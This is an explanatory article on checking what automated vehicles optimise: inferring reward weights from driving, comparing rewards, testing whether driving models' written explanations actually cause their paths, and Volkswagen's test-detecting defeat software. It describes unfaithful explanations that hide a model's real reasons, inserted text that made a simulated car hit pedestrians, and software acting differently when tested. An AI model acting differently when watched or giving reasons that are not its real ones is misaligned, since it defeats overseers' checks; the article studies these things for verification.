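*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to any number of weights. Each choice divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out the side on which the other option would have been better.

### Choosing scenes that narrow the range

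Each such scene has a break-even value, the delay divided by the intrusion. The tester learns most from a scene whose break-even value is in the middle of the remaining range, because whichever choice the vehicle makes then rules out half of that range. Three more scenes might go like this.

| Choice offered | Break-even value | What the car does | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 8 s or intrude 0.5 m | 16 s per metre | Waits | Above 16 |
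| Wait 20 s or intrude 0.5 m | 40 | Passes | 16 to 40 |
| Wait 14 s or intrude 0.5 m | 28 | Waits | 28 to 40 |
| Wait 8.5 s or intrude 0.25 m | 34 | Passes | 28 to 34 |
| Wait 23.25 s or intrude 0.75 m | 31 | Waits | 31 to 34 |

Varying the intrusion as well as the delay also tests the formula. Suppose the car had passed rather than wait 6 seconds when the intrusion was 0.25 metres. That would put the value below 24, but the 14-second wait had put it above 28, so no pair of weights fits both choices. A penalty that rises with the square of the intrusion would fit both, because the penalty for 0.25 metres would be only a quarter of that for 0.5 metres.

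A tester may learn nothing about the trade-off from ordinary traffic. On a wide road the car passes with full clearance and no delay, whatever its weights, so even a thousand such passes don't narrow the range. If a gap opens after 3 seconds and the intrusion would be 0.5 metres, the break-even value is 6, which is below the first range of 16 to 40, so the tester already knows that the car will wait. At that intrusion, only waits of between 8 and 20 seconds can narrow the range. A checker with many recorded drives should calculate the break-even value of every encounter with a cyclist and count those that fall inside the range, though there may be none even in a million kilometres.

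An operator needs fewer scenes to check a requirement than to estimate the exact ratio. Suppose it wants the car to treat a metre of clearance as worth between 25 and 35 seconds. It can give the car a choice between intruding by 0.5 metres and waiting. The car should wait if the delay is 12.5 seconds and pass if it is 17.5 seconds. A car that consistently does both meets the requirement.

### Allowing for inconsistent choices

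Real cars are less tidy. Sensor readings vary from run to run, and a car may wait in a scene on Monday and pass in the same scene on Tuesday. Under the strict method above, those two choices contradict each other and leave no possible weights at all. Maximum-entropy IRL instead assumes that better paths are more likely, but not certain:

P(path) = e^R(path) / Σ e^R(path i)

The sum runs over all candidate paths in the scene, and R(path) is a weighted sum of features such as delay and intrusion. The name refers to the distribution's entropy, which is the highest of any probability distribution that matches the average features of the observed driving. This means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

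The fitting goes in five steps:

1. Choose the features that might matter.
2. For each recorded scene, generate the paths the car could have taken and calculate their features.
3. Start with a guess at the weights and calculate each path's probability.
4. Compare the average features that these probabilities predict with the features of the actual drive, and adjust each weight in proportion to the difference.
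5. Repeat until the two roughly match.

In the 8-second scene, a first guess might be a = 0.25 and b = 2. Waiting then has a penalty of 2 points and passing has a penalty of 1, so the formula gives the car a 27% chance of waiting and predicts an average intrusion of 0.37 metres. The real car waited and did not intrude, so the update raises the penalty for intrusion and lowers the penalty for delay.

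If, over many runs, the car waits 88% of the time when the delay is 8 seconds and 27% of the time when it is 20 seconds, the best fit is a = 0.25 and b = 8, a ratio of 32 seconds per metre. Doubling both weights would keep the ratio but change the predictions to 98% and 12%. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistent the driver is, as *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) notes of its own fit.

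### A hundred drivers on Highway 101

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applied this method to recordings of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. The drivers were human, but the procedure would be the same for recordings of an automated car.

The researchers split each vehicle's journey into 50 five-second pieces, using 35 to fit the weights and 15 for testing. For each piece, they generated about 30 candidate paths, varying the speed and whether the vehicle stayed in its lane or moved left or right. The features were speed, acceleration, jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes), time gaps to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and how hard other drivers would have to brake. They then measured how far each model's predicted position was from the vehicle's real position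 after five seconds.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard formulas for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The fitted models had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues scored each on the closest of its three most likely paths, while the other two models produced only one path each. The difference between the first two rows is better evidence, and suggests that drivers weigh these things differently. One driver's weights favoured speed over comfort, and the model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking, which the driver did. For another driver, who seemed to care most about comfort, it gave 88% to staying in the lane.

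The estimates also depended on how the researchers modelled other drivers. In the main version, other drivers slow down if the car moves in front of them. When the other vehicles instead kept to their recorded paths, the shared weights fitted the training data slightly better, but the test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres, possibly because some realistic lane changes now looked like crashes. Leaving out the braking imposed on others raised the error to 3.41 metres.

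Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10 rather than learning it, because this made the model more accurate. Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that any large enough penalty would fit recordings of it about equally well, so an outsider can't tell from such recordings whether a car's crash penalty is adequate.

They also assumed that each driver's weights stay the same throughout. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) instead fits the weights at a single instant to capture momentary lapses of judgement. This suits investigating one dangerous manoeuvre, but a single instant provides little evidence for distinguishing between several weights.

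### Many rewards fit the same driving

A reward can predict driving well and still be the wrong one. Ng and Russell showed that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any driving optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes inferring a reward from behaviour as inherently ill-posed.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open when choices follow a noisy formula like the one above. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the car takes action a in situation s. For any function v that gives each situation a number, there is a reward that explains the car's choices perfectly:

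f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next situation)

Here λ measures how random the choices are and γ is the discount factor. The last two terms are a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged. With 1,000 situations and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 5,000 numbers. Because the action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, watching the car forever would reveal only 4,000 independent numbers and leave the other 1,000 undetermined.

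A car's objective is hard to infer from its driving because the car may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what the action leads to. Suppose a car slows down at every side road. Its objective may penalise speed near junctions, or it may penalise only collisions, in which case the car slows down because somebody could pull out. Both explanations can fit years of normal driving, and the distinction matters only when conditions change. A tester can change them by closing the side road with a barrier that the car can see. If the objective penalises only collisions, the car no longer has a reason to slow down.

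Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward governs the car in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, its choices determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for this when two or three drivers share a reward but act in different environments.

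These guarantees assume that the tester knows the probability of every action in every situation, how the environment responds, and how random the car's choices are. In practice, the tester has to estimate these, and if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Adding a constant to the reward changes nothing when all drives last equally long, but if the car can finish sooner, deducting a constant every second penalises delay.

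Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods avoid some of this ambiguity by tacitly assuming that drivers are short-sighted. For example, Huang and colleagues' model scores only the next five seconds, so it could wrongly infer that a driver who moves right for an exit a kilometre ahead prefers the right-hand lane.

### Goals and mistakes

So far the car has pursued its objective competently, if a little inconsistently. Suppose instead that it misjudges distances and perceives only 40% of any intrusion. If it values a metre of clearance at 80 seconds, it will wait for up to 16 seconds rather than intrude 0.5 metres, because it perceives the intrusion as 0.2 metres. A car with perfect perception that values a metre at 32 seconds would wait just as long. The two cars make the same choices in every scene in the table, although the first needs better perception and the second needs a different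 objective.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. They prove that for any proposed reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. A car that passes cyclists too closely may have a good planner and a reward that neglects cyclists. In principle, it could equally have the opposite reward and a planner that always picks the path that scores lowest on it.

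Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one, even though it seems contrived. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more characters of code, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The simplest explanations are useless, for example that the planner ignores its reward and follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation. Watching the car in more environments doesn't solve the problem by itself, since a sufficiently strange planner would fit those observations too. An investigator has to assume something about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone can't establish.

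Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inferring what people want, and nobody can directly inspect how a person plans. A car's planner is a program, so its supplier can document that it compares candidate paths and takes the one with the lowest cost, and engineers can test whether it does. Such evidence makes it reasonable to assume that the planner works this way, and engineers can then change the scene to distinguish between the remaining explanations of the car's behaviour.

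To make the cyclist easier to see, the tester repeats the scenes in good light, with a bright jacket and a plain background. If the car perceived the cyclist correctly in the original scenes, it will still wait for up to 16 seconds. If it had been missing 60% of the intrusion and now perceives all of it, it will wait for up to 40 seconds. Similar changes can test other explanations.

| Possible reason for passing too closely | Change to the scene | Result if this is the reason |
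|---|---|---|
| Intrusion costs too little | Make the cyclist easier to see | The car passes just as soon |
| The car misjudges the cyclist's position | Make the cyclist easier to see | It waits longer |
| It expects too long a wait | Let it see the end of the oncoming queue | It waits longer |
| It can't follow slow traffic | Replace the cyclist with a slow tractor that fills the lane | It follows the tractor badly too |

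This only works if the weights stay the same when the scene changes. A null result can also mislead, because a badly aligned camera misplaces a cyclist in a bright jacket as much as one in a dark coat. The car would then pass both equally soon even though its objective was sound. The car's internal records would settle this if they show where it located the cyclist.

### Asking the planner to compare paths

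Brown and colleagues show that watching a car's actions alone can never prove that its objective exactly matches a person's, because the car might act differently the next time. If the car waits in all 20 of 20 runs, it could still intrude in up to about 14% of such encounters, at 95% confidence.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can check a planner's objective exactly by asking the planner for its reward weights, sample rewards, its estimates of future reward, or its preference between two paths. The proof assumes that the planner always maximises its reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows. Comparing paths is probably the easiest of these checks to put in a contract. For example, the operator submits two paths past a cyclist, and the supplier's planner returns the one with the higher reward, without revealing any weights.

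Brown and colleagues used a driving simulator to generate preferences between pairs of paths from a known reward, then reduced them to a short test. The best tests classified all the candidate rewards correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%, which is too low for approving a vehicle. People's answers are less consistent than answers computed from a known reward, and their reasons may not match the features in the test.

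### How far apart are two rewards?

An operator who has estimated the car's reward will want to compare it with the one they asked for, but subtracting one set of numbers from the other is misleading. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the difference much larger without changing the car's behaviour. The difference can also be tiny when the behaviour is opposite, as with two very small rewards of opposite sign.

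*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids both problems. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. It then scores a sample of possible driving steps with both functions and calculates the correlation ρ between the scores:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent in this sense, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. Calculating it doesn't require training a policy.

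The distance between two rewards depends heavily on the sample. Suppose the operator wants a metre of intrusion to count as much as 40 seconds of delay, but the car's reward counts it as 16. Suppose also that there is no shaping, and that delay and intrusion vary independently in the sample, with standard deviations of 10 seconds and 0.25 metres. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.92 and the distance is 0.20. If the sample contains few close passes, so that the standard deviation of intrusion is only 0.025 metres, the distance falls to 0.03, even though the rewards disagree about cyclists as much as before.

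EPIC can also sample impossible steps, such as a car being on a motorway one moment and in a car park the next, because it picks the start and end of a step independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives unreliable scores for steps unlike its training data. It proposes a measure called DARD, which accounts for how the environment moves from one situation to the next.

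Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, offer stronger guarantees with a family of measures called Standardised Reward Comparison. These also ignore differences between rewards that average out over the possible next situations. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the car's reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, the most the operator can lose by its own reward from using that policy is

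loss ≤ U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × distance

where U is a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower limit as well, so a large distance means that some policy the car's reward favours really would be costly for the operator. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small artificial worlds. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

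A STARC calculation needs both reward functions in full, a discount factor, and a simulator or other source of realistic driving steps. The proofs cover only worlds with a finite number of situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated robot arm, where positions vary continuously. The estimated distance between two rewards that differed only by shaping was 0.90, when it should have been 0. For a reward with the opposite sign, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, so an operator could use them to see which of two releases is closer to its intent, but shouldn't use them to set a pass mark.

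### Whose driving should a car copy?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can also help design cars. A manufacturer could fit the reward weights to an owner's driving so that her car drives as she does. This assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode through parts of it in automated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

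Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, and on average people chose a more defensive one. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. One student complained about their own lane change that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

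The study was small, the simulator didn't move, and the students could choose only among four styles. The statistical test treated each person's ratings on different tasks as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The preference for defensive driving was clear on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several students drove more defensively than the defensive car and still preferred the car's style.

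Later simulator studies had broadly similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that only some people preferred a style like their own, while most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. Many of its subjects misclassified their own driving. *MAVERIC* (2023) found that a person's own style does help predict the style they prefer, along with their personality and how similar the car's driving seems to their own. Its method therefore learns the person's style first, then makes it more or less aggressive.

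A manufacturer that copies an owner's driving may therefore give her a car that drives more aggressively than she wants, and asking her to describe her style may not help. It would do better to let her ride in the car while it drives in several unlabelled styles, then choose one each for motorways, junctions and city streets. Even then, her choices shouldn't determine how much room the car leaves a cyclist, because she has no right to trade away the cyclist's safety.

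## Comparing a driving model's explanations with its actions

Inferring a car's objective from its choices takes many carefully arranged scenes. Some newer driving models seem to offer a shortcut because they generate a written reason with each path, such as "Slow down for the cyclist ahead". NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* promotes its Alpamayo models by saying their explanations enable "transparency and safety auditing". An auditor who relies on these explanations needs to know whether the written reason had anything to do with the path.

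### How a model produces a reason and a path

A vision-language-action (VLA) model joins a language model that can process images to a part that outputs driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of its explaining models, describes three steps:

1. The model converts the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units that a language model works with.
2. The language model generates a short reason of about 40 tokens, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation.
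3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into accelerations and steering for the next six seconds or so.

All this takes 99 milliseconds, of which the reason takes 70.

According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert draws on everything the language model has processed, including the images and past motion, and not just the text of the stated reason. The text may have caused the path, in which case different text would have produced different driving. It may be a by-product, if the path depends only on the images and motion. Or it may be a rationalisation, even though it is generated before the path, if the network's internal signals had already settled the manoeuvre and the text only supplies a plausible reason for it.

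The driving model's explanations could be rationalisations because of how its training data were made. NVIDIA's annotators wrote some of the reasons in the data, and an AI model wrote most of them, after seeing what the human driver did next in a recorded drive. Both could cite only causes visible before the decision, which is a sensible precaution, but the driving model still learned to give the reasons an observer would give for someone else's driving.

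### Changing the text

To find out whether a model's explanation affects its path, a tester keeps the images, motion and random seed fixed, replaces the explanation, and measures how far the path moves. Rewording alone can move the path slightly, so the tester also tries a paraphrase and subtracts its effect.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four released models, on 799 scenes from the DriveLM data set and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. They deleted the text, replaced it with dots, reversed its decision, or substituted a decision from another scene. They also blanked the cameras to see how far a path moves when the model cannot see the road. The table gives some of the average shifts in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase from the three text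 edits.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision reversed | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

The presence of text affected the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than its content did. Reversing the decision stated in ORION's text changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to content, but even reversing the decision had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

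A small shift isn't always a fault, since a good planner should stay where it is if the altered text calls for a nudge to the right and a truck is standing there. Blanking the cameras is also a drastic change to compare against, so these figures are better for ranking models than for judging how much a particular reason influenced the plan.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests at Uber in the CARLA simulator, where altered text could keep affecting the car as it drove. They first reinserted each model's own text. This changed nothing in any of 24 experiments, so the insertion method did not itself disturb the path. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead shortened the distance Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres. The effect built up as the car drove, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20 metres behind its normal position.

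Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text telling the model that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and one in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the inserted text, it had stopped every time. Because NVIDIA trained the model on real footage, the simulated images may have weakened its vision and so exaggerated the text's influence. They therefore treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

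ORION's explanations clearly affected its driving, but not through their meaning, which shows why a tester has to check meaning as well as influence. The team took an explanation that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it throughout another drive. The explanation shortened the planned distance in 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order did so in 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times did so in 90%, by 0.85 metres.

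### A planner that could drive blind

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained their own models with parts of the input or output missing. Their data set, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from real drives in nuPlan, with reasons that an AI model wrote after seeing the human driver's path. They tested the models on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types.

| What the model had | Open-loop score over 3 seconds |
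|---|---|
| Cameras, motion and route, with reasoning | 92.56 |
| Cameras, motion and route, no reasoning | 92.58 |
| Motion and route only, no reasoning | 92.92 |
| Cameras only, with reasoning | 54.56 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the planner mostly extrapolates from the car's recent motion. When they replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

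The test partly explains this. Over three seconds, continuing as before is usually about right, so a blind planner can score well and reasoning could add little. An average score can also stay level while individual paths change, so measuring how far each path shifts, in metres, is more informative.

Another of their experiments avoids both problems. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the text gave the correct manoeuvre for the scene, such as a left turn, but the path went the opposite way.

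### Changing the scene

A tester can also edit the images and let the model generate new text and a new path. If the car slowed for a cyclist, removing the cyclist should change both the text and the path, while removing something irrelevant should leave them as they were.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to choose what to remove. At a junction, a green light is active because it is the reason the car is proceeding. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, but would matter if she stepped out. A parked car on the shoulder is a distractor. Sorting objects this way takes work. An AI model drafted the scene descriptions, and people had to correct 46% of them.

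In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues removed objects named in the models' explanations from the images, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. The new explanations never cited the missing object, which is good evidence that they depend on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had given a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. With the truck removed, the new explanation was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path hardly changed. The team doesn't report how many such cases there were.

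In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) blurred Alpamayo-R1's front camera images and covered a tenth of their area. Both the text and the path changed in 221 of 265 usable runs, only the path in 38, only the text in 5, and neither in 1. They call the 38 cases silent failures, because someone monitoring the text would not have noticed the change in path.

The 221 runs in which both the text and the path changed were counted as faithful, which is too generous. Of the 265 runs, the text changed in 226 and the path in 259. If the two were unrelated, we would still expect both to change in 226 × 259/265, or about 221 runs, which is the number observed. Because nearly every path changed, the experiment could hardly have detected a connection. Changing only the random seed also altered the explanation in 88 of 100 scenes with clean images. A tester therefore needs several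 runs of both the original and the edited scene, and should count only differences larger than those between seeds.

### Matching the stated manoeuvre to the path

The easiest test requires only a log of the model's explanations and paths. The tester labels each explanation with a manoeuvre, such as stopping or moving left, does the same for the corresponding path, and counts how often the labels match.

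Manalu and colleagues examined scenes where the model's explanation specified left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. Yet Mayumu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1 carried out every sideways nudge it stated, but failed to make 38% of its stated stops and 31% of its stated decelerations.

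The conflict probably comes from how each team defined a match. Manalu and colleagues judged whether a car went left or right by where its path ended. A car that travels 60 metres round a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres ends up about 9 metres to the right of its original heading, so a half-metre nudge to the left would count as going right. Bends are unlikely to explain everything, since the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" in Alpamayo-1.5 were only 1 centimetre apart. Mayumu and colleagues give a rule for turns but none for nudges, so their perfect result is hard to assess.

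The stopping rule is too strict in some cases because it requires the car to be almost stationary by the end of the path. A car that brakes gently from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop, which is longer than the path lasts, so it would fail even though it was stopping as stated. A tester should measure sideways movement from the lane centre and accept steady braking towards a stop.

The tester should fix these rules before scoring scenes that the developer has not used for training. The tester should also account for chance agreement. If the explanations call for a steady speed in 80% of scenes, and the car keeps a steady speed in 80%, the two will agree 68% of the time even if they are unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). In a harder test, someone reads an explanation, predicts what the car will do in edited versions of the scene, and compares the predictions with the car's paths in those versions.

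A driving model's explanations can closely match its actions without causing them. In Nguyen and colleagues' low-speed tests, ORION's driving matched 96.5% of its stated accelerations, although the meaning of its text had no effect on its driving. A green light, for example, can prompt both the text and the acceleration. Alpamayo-1.5's text did affect its driving, but at medium range from a stopped car, the text and the driving matched only 13% of the time. Often Alpamayo-1.5 had already slowed to a crawl when the stated action was still to slow down.

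### Rewarding consistency

Developers can also train a model to make its text match its path. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a simple program that rewards this match. The program converts the path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", works out the intended behaviour from the text, and gives 1 point if the two agree on both speed and steering. Otherwise it gives 0, including when the text is too vague to interpret. A separate AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation in the training data.

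NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

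In the second row, training for better reasoning raised the grade by almost half but made the text less accurate as a guide to the path, which should worry anyone who judges explanations by reading them. The consistency reward corrected this, and the path error also fell.

The consistency reward checks only whether the stated manoeuvre matches the car's path, so a model can earn it while giving a false reason. Suppose a car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is waiting, and only the light affected its path. "Stop for the red light" and "Stop for the pedestrian" both earn 1 point, although the second is false. The reasoning grade might favour the true explanation, but it relies on a reference explanation of why a human driver stopped, not why the model did. A model can earn the consistency point whether its text determines the path or only predicts a path that depends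 on something else. Only tests that change the text can tell these cases apart.

Tests with inserted text suggest that training strengthened the link between the model's explanations and its actions. According to Manalu and colleagues, NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-1.5 with reinforcement learning, whereas the released Alpamayo-R1 had only imitation learning. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text had three to five times less effect on Alpamayo-R1 than on Alpamayo-1.5. The cause isn't certain. Manalu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the only difference between the models, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

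A stronger link between a model's explanations and its actions doesn't make the explanations true. On a simulated suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time. Although the original text described the road incorrectly, it probably gave the actual reason the car had stopped.

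Better driving does not prove that a model's explanations are truthful. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that when models reasoned about what might have happened otherwise, their decisions became more cautious in general while their explanations became more varied. Such a model could have fewer accidents without its explanations becoming any more accurate.

### Using an explanation after an incident

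Explanations are most useful as evidence in a model like Alpamayo-1.5, which generates its text before the path. Its text changes when the named object disappears, and changing the text moves the path in the expected direction. Explanations may also help the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that training with reasons, rather than on paths alone, cut the path error on difficult scenes from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, it cut the share in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. Some of that gain may come from what the network learned in training rather than from the text it generates on the road.

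Suppose a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus and logs the explanation "Keep speed since the lane ahead is clear". To replay the decision, an investigator needs the images, recent motion, text, random seed and exact software version. She first reinserts the logged text to confirm that the replay gives the same path, then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Result | What it supports |
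|---|---|---|
| Text now calls for stopping for the bus | The car stops | Text can control the path here, so she should ask why the original left out the bus |
| Text now calls for stopping for the bus | The car continues | The logged reason probably did not determine the path |
| Bus removed from the images | Neither text nor path changes | The bus had no effect, whether the model missed it or gave it no weight |
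| Bus removed from the images | Only the path changes | The bus affected the driving in a way that the text left out |

Each result needs repeating with paraphrases and several seeds. A mention of the bus in the log would have been fairly good evidence that the model had registered it rather than simply failed to perceive it. Its omission is weaker evidence that the model missed it. Mayumu and colleagues counted 94 runs in which Alpamayo-R1 failed to mention a nearby pedestrian, but they defined "nearby" as within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, so many of those people may have been irrelevant to the drive.

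Even a truthful explanation won't reveal how much delay the car would accept to avoid passing a bus illegally. The investigator has to infer that from the car's choices in other scenes. She should also check when the system generated the explanation, because one produced after the drive can't have influenced the car's path.

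## Finding hidden functions that serve someone other than the owner

A vehicle's software can be built to behave well until a condition occurs, such as the end of a test or a stay in a particular workshop, and then do something that benefits someone other than the owner. The checks described so far assume that a vehicle behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which is false for such software. Neither test drives nor the vehicle's own explanations will reveal the hidden function unless the condition occurs during the check.

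The best-documented cases involve diesel cars and trains. Their software relied on inputs that automated vehicles also have, including time, distance travelled, steering angle and satellite position.

### How a Volkswagen recognised a test

Regulators have traditionally measured a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car still while its wheels turn on rollers. A driver follows a published speed profile. The American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 mph. Publishing the profile lets anyone repeat the test, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly how the car will be driven.

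American law prohibits defeat devices, meaning features that weaken emission controls in conditions a driver can expect in normal use, with exceptions such as protecting the vehicle from damage. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so they didn't measure the extra carbon monoxide. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

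Volkswagen's version was much more elaborate. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed it from the software of the engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and exhaust treatment. The software used a signal called the "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer was Volkswagen. A value of 1 meant the car might be undergoing a test, and 0 meant normal driving.

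The signal could become 1 only when the engine started, and only if temperatures and air pressure were within set limits. These limits were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the coolant) that nearly every trip met them. The software then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. Each known test had an upper and a lower curve, and the distance had to stay between them.

If the curves for one test allowed between 4.5 and 5.5 km after ten minutes, a car that had covered 5 km by then could still be taking that test on the rollers. A car that had covered only 3 km in heavy traffic could not, so the software would rule out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every test on its list, it switched to normal driving.

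The software therefore treated each trip as a test until the driving showed otherwise. This suited Volkswagen because a car that left test mode late only ran cleanly for longer, while one that left it during a test could have failed.

In normal driving, the software could recirculate less exhaust gas through the engine. Recirculation cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted 50,000 miles under normal load, but Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000. The hidden function spared Volkswagen that problem but exposed everyone who breathed the exhaust to more nitrogen oxides.

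### Measuring the cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary use. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the team fitted portable equipment to three cars and drove them on set routes in California. It drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

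One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The work was cheap, with a project award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, prompting federal and Californian regulators to investigate. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes cars that met the emissions standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen has admitted using the software that caused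 this difference.

Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove that a car recognises tests. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. The manufacturers didn't hide the features responsible and claimed that legal exemptions covered them. A checker who finds such a difference still has to find out which condition causes it and whether that condition justifies the change in the car's behaviour.

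### What the code contained

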